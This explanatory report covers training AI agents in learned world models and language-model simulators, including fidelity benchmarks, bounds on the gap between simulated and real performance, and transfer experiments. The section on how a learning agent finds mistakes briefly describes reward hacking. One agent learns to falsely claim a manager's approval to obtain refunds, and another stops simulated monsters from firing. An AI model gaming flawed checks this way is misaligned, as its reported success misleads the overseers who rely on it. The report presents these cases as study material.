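Simulating a game frame by frame doesn't necessarily save time. Minecraft runs at 20 frames per second, so 24,000 actions would take 20 minutes in the game and about 19 minutes in the model on one H100. Dreamer avoids simulating whole games by starting rollouts from recorded moments and estimating the reward that would come after they end. A text simulator can save much more time, because a language model can write the result of an hour-long command in seconds.

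Learned world models use far more hardware now than in 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained each network for their first experiment, a car-racing game, in under an hour on one graphics chip. Hafner and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips for their models, and they note that video models like Genie often need many chips to run a single scene in real time. For comparison, Tang and colleagues trained their tool-using agent with eight chips, including those for the simulator.

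### The case for expensive actions

The argument for learned models is stronger when a real action is slow, expensive or dangerous than it is for Minecraft, where a developer could run the game itself at little cost. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents only where trying things out takes little time or money, as in board games and competition mathematics. A robot can act only as fast as its motors allow, an AI engineering agent may wait hours for a model to train, and a scientific experiment can take months.

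Slow feedback also makes learning less stable. By the time a result arrives, the developer may have updated the agent many times using other results. To correct for this, the training method divides the current agent's probability of taking the action by the agent's probability when it acted. If every update makes the action 2% more likely, this ratio is $1.02^{100}$, or about 7, after 100 updates. Methods such as GRPO are designed for ratios close to 1 and limit the effect of larger ones, so the agent may learn little or nothing from the result.

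Yang also sees problems with the alternatives. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and agents that only imitate them often fail in unfamiliar situations. Learning from a fixed set of recordings without a world model tends to be unstable and is usually limited to one task. Hand-written simulators leave out real-world details. Yang therefore proposes that agents practise mostly in a learned model and occasionally act in the real world, to check them and to collect data that improves the model.

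The main difficulty is that when actions are expensive, so is the training data. Yang admits that science and engineering lack the experimental records a world model would need, and asks researchers to start logging experiments systematically. When Yang trained video models on robot and human data, the training loss kept falling as model size rose from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models will predict better, but Yang acknowledges that the real test is how well an agent trained in the model performs in the real world.

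### Robots

Robotics is the best-developed example. A video model predicts what the camera would show after each movement, and a second model classifies the video as a success or failure. Yang cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that improved robot policies through reinforcement learning in a learned model, with far less real interaction than reinforcement learning on physical robots requires. Yang gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how capable the robots became.

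Hafner and colleagues also trained their world model on robot recordings. People could then control the simulated robot to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel. Like SIMA's first run in Genie, this tested the simulated world but did not train an agent in it.

According to Yang, robot models may generate events that could not happen, and ordinary video contains no direct information about depth. The models may also fail when the first frame or the instruction is unfamiliar, and Yang is unsure whether more data or better designs would solve this.

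### Computer screens

Computer use is cheaper than robotics, but it can be dangerous. An agent practising on a real account might transfer money, delete files or reveal private information. A simulated screen lets it make these mistakes harmlessly.

Yang describes two ways to build a world model of a screen. A video model can generate the screen images, as NeuralOS does for a whole operating system, or a language model can write a working copy of an application in HTML and JavaScript. The copy runs as ordinary software, so only the first method replaces execution with prediction.

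Screens are difficult for video models because small errors matter more than they do in a landscape. The agent has to read small text and click on exactly the right button, so Yang considers high resolution essential. Genie 3 often produces legible text only when the user's description includes it, and text in Genie 4's worlds is reportedly still unreliable. Qwen-AgentWorld avoids this problem by describing the screen in words.

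Images and words don't show what happens behind the screen. When an agent clicks "Pay", the simulator has to guess whether the payment would go through, much like the refund rule in the booking example. Yang warns that an agent trained this way may still struggle with the live system, even if the simulator looks identical to it.

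## How closely simulated responses match real ones

A simulator's fidelity is how closely its observations match those the real environment would have returned. A response can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so fidelity is hard to express as a single number. Suppose the agent in the earlier booking example cancels the flight, and the simulator replies that the customer will get $240 back. There are four things to check:

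- **Plausible form:** the reply has the fields and wording that an airline's program would use.
- **Factual correctness:** the real program would also have refunded $240 for this ticket.
- **Consistent state:** if the agent lists the customer's bookings afterwards, the flight appears as cancelled.
- **Correct reward:** the attempt gets the score that a check of the real database would have given it.

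A quick look at a simulator's output can be misleading, because people notice form first and language models are very good at making form plausible. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead compare simulated responses with the output of real software.

### Scoring responses against recordings

The Qwen team built AgentWorldBench to test their own simulator and its rivals. They had five models work on tasks from nine agent benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. Each of the benchmark's 2,170 samples covers one turn of a recording. The simulator receives the real history up to that turn and the agent's next action, and has to predict what the environment returned.

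GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real observation and gives it 1 to 5 points for each of the five qualities described earlier. Here too, how exact the match must be depends on the content:

| Content | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The result of a calculation | Exact match |
| Already in the environment | The installed version of a compiler | Right format and plausible |
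| Created at run time | A timestamp or process number | Right format and range |

The benchmark counts a simulated process number of 42731 as correct even if the real one was 18204, so it tests whether a simulator behaves like a typical computer. It doesn't test whether the simulator matches a particular computer, which a developer training an agent for a specific company's systems would need to know.

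The larger version of *Qwen-AgentWorld* had the best average score, 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 at 58.25. The best score was about 70 for MCP tools and 68 for software engineering, but only 37.82 for search. Web content changes constantly, and a simulated search result that contradicts the reference answer gets no credit for factuality.

These scores average ratings on several criteria, so they are not percentages of correct responses. Suppose a simulated search result gets 5 for format and consistency, 3 for realism and quality, but only 1 for factuality because its main claim is false. Its average is 3.4, which becomes 60 if 1 point corresponds to 0 on the final scale and 5 points to 100. That is higher than the best simulator's average. A score of 58.71 could come from many responses like this one, or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones.

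The scores also depend on the judge. When the Qwen team tried three judges, Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing simulators than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

The comparison may favour Qwen's simulator, because its training rewarded the same five qualities that the comparison measures. Training raised the larger model's score from 54.74 to 58.71, and part of that gain could come from learning to produce responses that judges score highly. However, the team reports that separate checks by a program support the main results.

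### Correct reply, wrong state

*EnvSimBench* tests simulators on 400 samples from 167 small environments, such as a mutual fund manager and a login system, which run as Python programs. Each sample is one tool call. The simulator receives the environment's complete state before the call and the tool's source code, which is much more information than most simulators get. It has to predict the tool's reply and list every change the call makes to the state. A program, instead of a judge, then checks whether the reply and the resulting state exactly match the real ones.

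The table shows the results for seven leading models. GLM-5, for example, performed very differently on the two checks.

| Changes made by the call | Correct state, range of seven models | GLM-5, correct state | GLM-5, correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 100% | 77% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 24% | 92% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 28% | 90% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 22% | 86% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 2% | 90% |
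| 6 | 0–8% | 4% | 60% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 28% | 70% |

The models nearly always predicted correctly when a call would change nothing, but they rarely predicted several changes correctly at once. Scores partly recover at the bottom of the table, mostly because of repetitive calls, such as one that blocks ten consecutive dates in a calendar. The best overall score for predicting the state was 42.3%, compared with the 25% that a simulator would score by always predicting no change.

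Reasoning before answering raised the best overall score only slightly, to 43.5%. Training helped slightly more, with a 4-billion-parameter model scoring 45.3% after training on 6,230 examples from other environments. But that model was also right only 2% of the time when there were five changes.

Many of the errors were omissions. For example, a call that returns a piece of equipment should update four fields and add a log entry, but no model got all five changes right. When models failed on calls that required three or more changes, they left out 68–79% of new entries like this one.

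In other cases, a model's general knowledge overrode what was in the prompt. One call submitted three wildlife sightings, and the real program accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. In another sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress.

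Some failures were unavoidable. In a call that checks a one-time login code, Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields that would change but got the time of the check wrong by 34 seconds. AgentWorldBench would have accepted any plausible time. Values that depend on the clock or are generated at run time appear in 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. If every such failure counted as a success, GPT-5.4's score on these calls would rise only from 19% to about 42%.

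The most worrying errors for training are the ones the agent can't see. On calls that made one to five changes to the state, four of the models still wrote the correct reply in 60–100% of the cases where they predicted the wrong state. In the login example, three models wrote the correct reply but did not update the field recording that the check had succeeded. An agent would reasonably believe it had logged the user in, but a later tool that checked that field would reject its request. The agent could then learn to avoid a sequence of actions that works in the real system.

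*EnvSimBench* cautions that its results may not carry over to environments with implicit rules, or to ones that nobody can run for comparison. A model simulating an airline, for example, usually has to guess the refund rule and must reconstruct the state from the conversation. The Qwen team also found that without a detailed initial state, their simulator became less accurate and agents learned less from it. The benchmark understates how good simulators are by requiring an exact match, but it also gives them the state and the code, which raises their scores.

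### From single errors to whole attempts

Both benchmarks start each sample from a correct history or state, so one bad prediction can't affect the next. In training, a simulator's response becomes part of the history it uses for later predictions. If each of 50 responses independently has a 0.98 probability of being correct, the probability that all are correct is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36.

An agent can still learn from an attempt that contains an error. Whether an agent that succeeds in the simulator also succeeds in reality matters more for training, and a simple bound limits how far the two success rates can differ.

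Let $\varepsilon$ be the error per turn in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and simulated environments give to any set of observations. It is 0 if the two behave identically and 1 if they never return the same thing. Now imagine running the same agent in both environments for $H$ turns:

1. Give the agent the same random draws in both runs. As long as it has seen the same observations, it takes the same actions.
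2. At each turn, pair the random outcomes of the two environments so that they agree as often as possible. They then differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Add up these probabilities. The chance that the two runs differ at any point is at most $H\varepsilon$.
4. If the runs never differ, they can receive different scores only when the reward model makes a mistake. Call the probability of this $\varepsilon_R$.

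The real and simulated success rates therefore satisfy

$$|S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{sim}}| \le H\varepsilon + \varepsilon_R$$

Over 10 turns with an error of 0.02 per turn, the simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 0.2 plus the reward error. If the rewards were perfect, an agent that succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts would succeed in at least 60% of real ones. Over 50 turns the limit reaches 1, which is uninformative because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. Multiplying the probabilities of agreement instead of adding those of disagreement gives a tighter limit of $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 0.64, but this is still too loose to be much use. The reward error can also be large. SWE-World's reward model gave a different result from the real tests on 23% of patches.

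Chen and colleagues' proof for DreamGym similarly limits the gap between real and simulated total reward to half the earlier penalty for simulator errors. With the same settings as before, which suit attempts of about ten turns, a transition error of 0.02 adds 3.6 to this limit. The formula allows a reward at every step, so the total could reach 10, and 3.6 is 36% of that, compared with 20% for the simpler limit. But DreamGym gives only one reward, of at most 1, at the end of a successful attempt. The gap can't exceed 1 anyway, so a limit of 3.6 adds no information.

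The penalty is twice the gap because the simulator's score for the agent might be too low before an update and too high afterwards. The simpler limit is doubled for the same reason. With 10 turns and an error of 0.02, an improvement in the simulator guarantees a real improvement only if it is larger than 40 percentage points plus twice the reward error.

The simpler limit, unlike DreamGym's worst-case penalty, also holds if $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the situations the agent reaches. This makes the limit easier to satisfy, but it then applies only to the agent used to measure the error. Neither benchmark's score can be substituted for $\varepsilon$, which is stricter than AgentWorldBench in some ways. For example, a simulator that always invents a different file name from the real one has an error of 1, even if the name doesn't affect the task.

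### How a learning agent finds the mistakes

Training changes what the agent does, and therefore which of the simulator's errors matter. Suppose a simulated cancellation tool grants a refund whenever the agent writes that a manager has approved it, while the real tool would check for the approval. At first, the agent might write this in 1% of its attempts, so the flaw barely affects the average error. But those attempts succeed, so GRPO makes them more common. After enough updates, the agent might do it every time, and the average error would be much larger even though the simulator hasn't changed.

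Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to exploit a flaw in its simulator by stopping the simulated monsters from firing. A simulator can also respond inaccurately when an agent reaches situations its training data didn't cover, even if the agent isn't exploiting a flaw. Li, Wang and colleagues call this hallucination drift and consider it an open problem for simulators that write free-form text.

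More training data improves simulators more in some environments than in others. Li, Wang and colleagues report that trained simulators predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in simple text worlds such as ALFWorld, where 20,000 recordings were enough. For a large collection of software tools, predictions were still improving at 160,000 recordings. Another approach is to update the simulator as the agent changes. DynaWeb trains both together, but it still needs some data from the real environment because it mixes real expert attempts into the simulated ones.

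Simulated users can also make an agent look better than it is. In the experiment mentioned earlier, agents succeeded much less often when Naous and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o as the user with UserLM-8b, their model trained on real conversations. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that using prompted assistants as simulated users systematically overestimates agents' performance. The experiment compares two simulators, not a simulator with real users, but the one trained on real conversations is probably more realistic.

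Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a simulated user is realistic. A simulator can then score well by behaving as the judge expects people to behave, even if real people behave differently. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend testing with real participants, which is still rare. HumanLM, which models a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, was tested this way. In a blind study, participants found its responses the closest to their own.

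### Programs instead of predictions

The main alternative is to have a language model write the environment as a program and then run that program. Agent World Model, a February 2026 project, produced the more than 1,000 database-backed environments mentioned earlier. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, each tool call becomes a database query, and a program can check conditions before and after the call. Reinforcement learning in these environments improved agents' performance on BFCL and other benchmarks unlike the training tasks.

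In the booking example, a program of this kind would keep track of the fare and the cancellation, but its refund rule might be wrong because a language model wrote it without seeing the airline's real software. Running a program therefore keeps the state consistent but doesn't ensure that the simulation is factually correct. Li, Wang and colleagues add that no general standard exists for deciding whether an invented environment is correct, so each project has its own checks.

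*EnvSimBench* in effect compares language models with programs as simulators, because its environments are programs from EnvScaler. Even the best of the seven models failed to reproduce the programs' state in most samples. But Tang and colleagues' agents did about as well on BFCL when trained with simulated tools as when trained with EnvScaler, so greater consistency doesn't always produce a better agent, at least on tests like BFCL.

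Programs are also suitable only when someone can write down the environment's rules. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend programs for games, software interfaces and other systems with fixed behaviour, and language models for environments that depend on broad knowledge, such as the open web.

### Informative rather than exact

Some researchers reply that this standard of fidelity is too demanding. Chen and colleagues consider varied and informative experience more important than realism. The Qwen team go further and deliberately make their simulator behave unusually, for example by returning incomplete results so that the agent has to ask again. Agents trained with either simulator have improved on real tasks, despite the simulators' errors.

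An agent can still learn from a reward model that makes random errors. Suppose the model misjudges an attempt with probability $q$, whatever the agent did. A successful attempt then receives an average reward of $1-q$ and a failed one receives $q$, so the difference between them is $1-2q$. If $q$ is 0.23, the difference is 0.54 instead of 1, and the agent learns more slowly but in the right direction. Similarly, random errors in tool responses are often harmless because they don't consistently favour one way of acting over another.

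A simulator's errors are often systematic. In one example from *EnvSimBench*, four of the seven models simulating a tool gave a returned piece of equipment the same incorrect status, a plausible word that appears nowhere in the tool's code. An agent trained with any of those four could repeatedly learn the same error. Comparing the simulator with a second model might not reveal the error, since both could make it.

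A better measure of fidelity would count only errors that change what the agent does. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a method called BehR that attempts this. They point out that a simulated shop page can be almost identical to the real one but leave out the product the agent needs, while a page with very different wording can lead to the right click. BehR takes the action $a$ that an agent chose in a recording, and asks how likely a fixed reference agent $\pi$ would be to choose it after seeing the real observation $o$ or the simulated one $\hat{o}$. The simulator's reward is

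$$-\,\big|\log \pi(a \mid \hat{o}) - \log \pi(a \mid o)\big|$$

which is highest, at 0, when both observations make the action equally likely. Training with this reward made simulators substantially better at preserving the outcome of whole tasks, without reducing how often their individual predictions were exactly right. However, BehR checks only the recorded action, so a simulated page could pass even if it contained a false shortcut that an agent would later learn to use.

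## How far simulated training carries over to real tasks

The most direct way to test whether a simulator is good enough for training is to train an agent in it and then give the agent real tasks. Fidelity scores aren't enough, because an agent may learn useful habits from inaccurate responses or fail to learn from accurate ones. Researchers call success on the real tasks transfer, but they use the term for results that vary widely in strength.

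Skills learned in a simulator transfer most easily to the environment it imitates, as when an agent practises in a simulated copy of an online shop and then uses the shop itself. Transfer to unfamiliar environments is harder, as when the same agent has to book a flight on a website that the simulator never imitated. Transfer is hardest for long tasks in live systems, where an agent takes hundreds of actions on accounts and servers that other people are using, and can't undo all its mistakes. A developer who secretly trained an agent would probably want it for this kind of work, and a good score in the shop is only weak evidence that the agent would succeed at it.

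### What a fair test needs

To measure how much performance an agent loses by training in simulation, researchers have to train two copies of the same model, one in the simulator and one in the real environment, and test both on real tasks. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between simulated and real environments into four groups: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes in response, and how the agent earns rewards. A test of simulated tool responses should change only those responses and keep the tasks, the available actions and the method of determining the reward the same. Few experiments do this, partly because the simulator often determines the reward too, as it did in Simia's comparison on office tasks.

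The amount of training should also be equal, measured by either the number of attempts or the budget. Matching attempts shows how much the agent learns from each one, while matching budgets shows whether simulation is worth using, since a cheaper environment allows more attempts.

Finally, the test needs the agent's score before training. Let $S_0$ be that score on real tasks, $S_{\text{sim}}$ the score after Sim RL and $S_{\text{real}}$ the score after Real RL. The share of the benefit that survives the switch to simulation is

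$$\frac{S_{\text{sim}} - S_0}{S_{\text{real}} - S_0}$$

If an agent solves 30% of real tasks before training, 42% after reinforcement learning (RL) in simulation and 50% after RL in real sandboxes, simulation achieves 12/20, or 0.6, of the gain from real sandboxes. This ratio becomes unreliable when RL in real sandboxes gains little, because solving a few more or fewer tasks would change it a lot.

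*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* uses a quicker check that requires no training. An agent attempts each task once in the real environment and once in the simulator. The actions from the simulated attempt are then replayed in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's usual success rate in the real environment. If the agent usually solves 80% of tasks and 60% of the replays succeed, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio near 1 means that the simulator leads the agent to actions that also work in reality. It doesn't show that an agent would improve by training in the simulator, and a replayed list of actions can't adapt to an unexpected response.

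### DreamGym and 80,000 real transitions

Chen and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of simulated and real training. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using both GRPO and PPO, an older RL method. Some agents trained only in DreamGym, while others collected 80,000 transitions in the real environments, meaning working versions of WebShop, ALFWorld and a smaller version of WebArena. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO.

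| Environment | 80,000 real transitions | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| ALFWorld | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| WebArena | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |

The other models show a similar pattern. Averaged over all three models and both RL methods, agents trained in DreamGym scored below those trained in the real environments by 1.7 points on WebShop and 5.6 points on ALFWorld, where they scored lower in every comparison. On WebArena, they scored higher in every comparison, by 5.4 points on average.

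WebArena is a poor standard for judging a simulator, however, because it has no reliable way to reset a website between attempts, and RL barely works in the real environment. DreamGym's agents also failed most of the tasks, scoring at most 14.5% in the paper's table. Chen and colleagues write that these agents succeeded more than 30% of the time, but they may have meant the relative improvement over Real RL, which was at least 37% in every comparison.

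DreamGym also generates new tasks to suit the agent's current ability, and the agents trained in the real environments didn't get these. Without the extra tasks, DreamGym's WebShop score was 57.3%, almost 8 points below the 65.0% from training in the real environment (Real RL). This gap is probably a better estimate of how much performance is lost by replacing the environment alone. Chen and colleagues' table omits the untrained agents' scores, so one can't calculate what share of the benefit of real training DreamGym kept.

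A short period of real training more than made up the loss in most cases. Agents that began in DreamGym and then trained on 5,000 real transitions (roughly 500 attempts, at about ten steps each) beat agents trained on 80,000 real transitions in 15 of 18 comparisons. A developer could therefore do most of the training in simulation and use a real environment only briefly at the end. That brief use would be much harder to notice than a full training run.

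DreamGym's simulator had learned from recordings of these same three environments, so the table shows transfer to environments it imitates. To test transfer to unfamiliar environments, Chen and colleagues trained agents for WebShop and tested them on WebArena, and vice versa. Both groups of agents outscored models trained by imitation on the test environment itself. Those models were easy to beat on WebArena, where they scored only 5.5% to 7.3%, but they scored 32% to 35% on WebShop. When agents moved from web tasks to the household tasks of ALFWorld, their performance dropped sharply.

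### Practice on simulated software

The experiments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* use larger agents and tasks closer to ordinary computer work. In the first, an agent with 35 billion parameters trained in the 4,000 simulated OpenClaw environments. The Qwen team produced this many by changing the contents of the simulated computers, rephrasing the users' requests and combining simple goals into longer ones. A written checklist for each task determined the reward, and each attempt could last up to 50 turns. Training raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two tests of multi-step digital work. The team didn't train an agent on real OpenClaw tasks for comparison.

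The second experiment used tools accessed through MCP. The team tested the agent on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications, and on MCPMark, which has 127 tasks involving files, databases and services such as GitHub and Notion. A program checks the result of each task. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before Sim RL | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Sim RL without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
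| Sim RL with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions told the simulator to create difficulties for the agent, such as returning an error at a particular point, splitting a result over several pages, or letting part of a batch operation fail. Without these instructions, training lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon and helped it complete only about four more tasks on MCPMark. With them, it completed about 16 more tasks on MCPMark. Its success rate on MCPMark's database tasks rose from 28.6% to 47.6%, but it did no better on GitHub tasks and still failed every task that used Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser.

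The controlled simulator's instructions made the tasks harder, but they also specified the format of its responses and the final state that would count as success. The Qwen team attribute the failure of uncontrolled training to a lack of such grounding, so the extra difficulty may not fully explain what the agent learned. An experiment that gave the simulator the same information without the deliberate errors would show how much the difficulty contributed.

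### A search engine for worlds that don't exist

For search, the Qwen team invented 1,000 worlds. For each one, they gave language models real documents about a subject and had them design a database that such documents might describe. A language model filled the database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. A query then extracted an answer from the database, and a model wrote a question to match. Automatic checks made sure that the facts followed realistic patterns but couldn't be found with a real search engine.

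One such world has a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented models. Suppose the agent has to list the five best-selling phones with their prices. It sends a query to Qwen-AgentWorld, which writes a page of search results under instructions to "tease information without fully answering". The results might name two of the phones and mention a review of a third, so the agent has to open pages, try other queries and combine what it finds.

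When the facts are invented, an agent can't answer from memory, so it has to learn to search. It also can't mistake what it read during training for facts about the real world, whereas a simulator that imitates real search results might teach it plausible falsehoods.

The team tested the agents on WideSearch, whose 200 tasks require an agent to fill in a table with information from the live web. The main score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. Row F1 does the same for complete rows. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

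| Agent | Item F1 before and after | Gain | Row F1 before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.02 → 50.31 | 16.29 | 13.72 → 24.21 | 10.49 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.11 → 73.98 | 3.87 | 45.69 → 51.74 | 6.05 |

These agents never used a real search engine during their simulated training, and they practised on pages about made-up events. They still improved on the live web, which is some of the best evidence that skills learned entirely in simulation can carry over to real tasks.

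### Did simulation beat the live engine?

The team also trained the 35-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning with a live search engine and compared the two kinds of training over the first 60 steps. Simulated training raised the agent's item F1 from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with live search raised it to 45.6, so the gain from simulation was about 1.4 times as large.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the simulator deliberately held back information while the live engine returned its usual results. Both agents learned to send fewer queries, about 3.5 per attempt instead of 5. The missing information led the agent trained in simulation to open more pages, 4.0 per attempt instead of 2.5. The agent trained with the live engine often found enough information in the search results and went from 2.5 pages to 1.5. Opening more pages was an advantage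 on WideSearch, which rewards complete tables.

A developer could teach the same habit with a real search engine by shortening its results before the agent sees them. Without a comparison to that setup, the 4.7-point lead may come from harder practice rather than from simulation itself. The training questions must also have differed, because a live engine can't answer questions about invented facts. Still, real practice raised the score by 11.6 points and simulated practice by 16.3, so simulation was at least a workable substitute for this skill.

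### Why search gains so much

The search agents improved a lot, even though search had the lowest fidelity of any domain in AgentWorldBench. Ordinary Sim RL with MCP tools hardly helped, although those tools had some of the highest fidelity.

The explanation is mostly that the benchmark and the training require different things of the simulator. AgentWorldBench checks whether simulated search results agree with the real web. For training in an invented world, the simulator only has to stay consistent with the facts it has received. The agent needs to learn to try another query, compare sources, notice what is missing and keep going, and that procedure is much the same whether the phones are real or invented.

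A query doesn't change the environment, so one poor result won't necessarily ruin the rest of the attempt. But if a simulated database still returns a record the agent deleted, every later step may be wrong.

This argument applies only to the procedure. An invented web can't teach an agent which real websites are reliable, and its pages are probably tidier than real ones, with fewer broken links, login screens and advertisements. An agent that needs such knowledge would have to get it from earlier training or the live web.

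### Other explanations for the gains

Improvement on real tasks shows that the agents didn't only learn to exploit their simulators, but it doesn't show where the skill came from. A strong simulator might pass knowledge to a weaker agent through well-chosen responses, which would make the training more like tutoring than practice.

Some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a capable general-purpose model, simulated the OpenClaw environments, the agent gained only 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and nothing on QwenClawBench. The 397-billion-parameter search agent also improved, although the largest version of the simulator was no bigger. In DreamGym, an 8-billion-parameter simulator trained agents of about its own size, and in TRUSTEE, the agent and the simulator were the same model. Still, Qwen-AgentWorld had learned from over 10 million recordings of software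 that the agent might never have seen, and its simulated responses could pass some of that knowledge to the agent. The Qwen team used their 397-billion-parameter simulator for the OpenClaw and MCP experiments, and repeating them with the 35-billion-parameter version would help show how much this matters.

The simulator's prompt may also help the agents, because it often contains the answer or the conditions for success. The Qwen team reply that the agents improved on separate benchmarks in real environments, and that no test questions appeared in the training data. This is good evidence that the gains are real, since an agent doing a Tool Decathlon task has no such hints to read. But it doesn't show that a simulator could teach the same skill without that information in its prompt. The MCP prompts came from tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already solved in real MCP environments.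 A developer copying this method would need solved tasks, and someone would have to run real software to get them.

Some of the training tasks also resemble the tests. OpenClaw was completely new to the simulator, as the Qwen team say, but the agent practised on 4,000 OpenClaw-style tasks before it was tested on the same kind of work. For the agent, the test environment was closer to one it had practised in imitation than to an unfamiliar one. In the search experiment, the practice questions came from databases and WideSearch requires answers in tables, so the work was similar in form, though the facts were different. The MCP experiment is a stronger test of transfer to unfamiliar environments, at least for the applications that don't appear in the training tasks.

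Simulated training appears to have helped even the larger agent, which was already good at search, though small or weak agents may gain more because they have easy lessons left to learn. On WideSearch, the smaller agent closed 25% of the gap to a perfect item F1 score, and the larger one closed 13%. For complete rows, the shares were nearly equal, at 12% and 11%. This is a single comparison between two sizes of one model family.

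### Real pages without the live web

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent on real web pages without connecting it to the live web. The agent has 4 billion parameters and searches a local store of about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. For each training question, the researchers add related pages from the internet to the store and delete the page the question came from, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere. A search program retrieves the stored pages, and none of their contents are generated by a language model.

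RL in this local environment raised the agent's score from 55.6% to 71.3% on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and reasoning. The test used live search and page-reading services, so the skill carried over to the live web. During training, the agent learned to open more pages and send several queries at once. These habits developed at the same rate in the local environment and on GAIA, which makes it less likely that the agent was adapting to quirks of the local environment.

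The agent made 73.2 million tool calls during the run, which Qu and colleagues estimate would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 with commercial services. A local search took about 0.15 seconds instead of 1.5, and opening a page took 0.17 seconds instead of 7.9.

They also argue that local training matches or exceeds online training, because their agent beat AgentCPM-Explore, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on the live internet, on all eight benchmarks. On GAIA, their agent scored 71.3% and AgentCPM-Explore scored 63.9%. But the two agents also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the environment. AgentCPM-Explore's developers provide more informative evidence. They reported that instability on the live web made their rewards noisy, and their agent gained only 3.8 points on GAIA from RL. A stable copy of the web can therefore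 be better for training than the live web, whether or not a language model writes the copy.

LiteResearcher mostly replays stored real pages rather than simulating them, which works for search because looking something up doesn't change the stored pages. It can be used to train a search agent without live traffic. Comparing agents trained on stored pages with agents trained on invented ones would show whether realistic content matters, but neither team has reported such a test.

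### Checks and failures in 2026

Independent researchers have rarely repeated these experiments. In one of the few outside checks, Tang and colleagues retested Simia's agent and found that it improved on airline tasks but got worse elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality as a recurring failure in the field and consider it widest for simulated users. Results are more consistent when models learn by imitation. Li, Wang and colleagues cite Word2World, in which models trained on 1,000 simulated attempts did as well as models trained on 1,000 real ones. SWE-World reports a similar result from comparing examples from Docker with examples from its simulator.

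Three newer projects show what happens when researchers apply simulation to slow or complicated work. All of them kept some real execution.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, train agents to do machine-learning experiments. Each attempt normally needs its own sandbox and GPU time. In their system, a language model of the same kind as the agent reads each solution and predicts its score. Training ran three to four times faster, and the researchers report that the agents matched or exceeded ones trained with standard RL. However, the system still executed the solutions for about 10% of the training tasks and used the true scores to correct the predicted ones.

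They also analyse why such corrections are necessary. Let $J^\star$ be the best real score that any agent could achieve on average, and $J_T$ the trained agent's real score after $T$ updates. If every reward comes from the simulator, then

$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J_T] \;\le\; \varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon(T)$ is the error from unfinished training, which shrinks as $T$ grows. $B$ is the largest systematic error in the simulator's scores, and $\sigma$ measures their random error. Smaller updates reduce the harm from random errors, but neither they nor longer training reduces the term with $B$. Because the formula is an upper limit, a biased simulator won't necessarily hold an agent back, but we can't rely on more training to fix the problem if it does.

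Under GRPO, if the simulator scores every attempt 0.2 too high, the group's average is also 0.2 too high and the error cancels. Errors do harm when they favour one attempt over another. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. If solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 usually get 0.6 in reality, the system uses 0.6. But they require that the curve never falls, so it can't correct the order of two attempts that the simulator ranked wrongly. In such cases, the executed tasks have to provide the correct signal.

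Simulators may often rank solutions wrongly. *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hybrid simulator for data-science agents that runs quick operations and predicts the results of slow ones, such as training a model. The simulator correctly predicted whether code would run in 95.0% of cases, but its accuracy in ranking solutions by performance was only 51.8%, about the same as guessing between two. An agent trained on such predictions could learn to write code that runs, but it would learn much less about which method works better. *DSWorld* nonetheless reports that its agents remained competitive while RL ran about 14 times faster.

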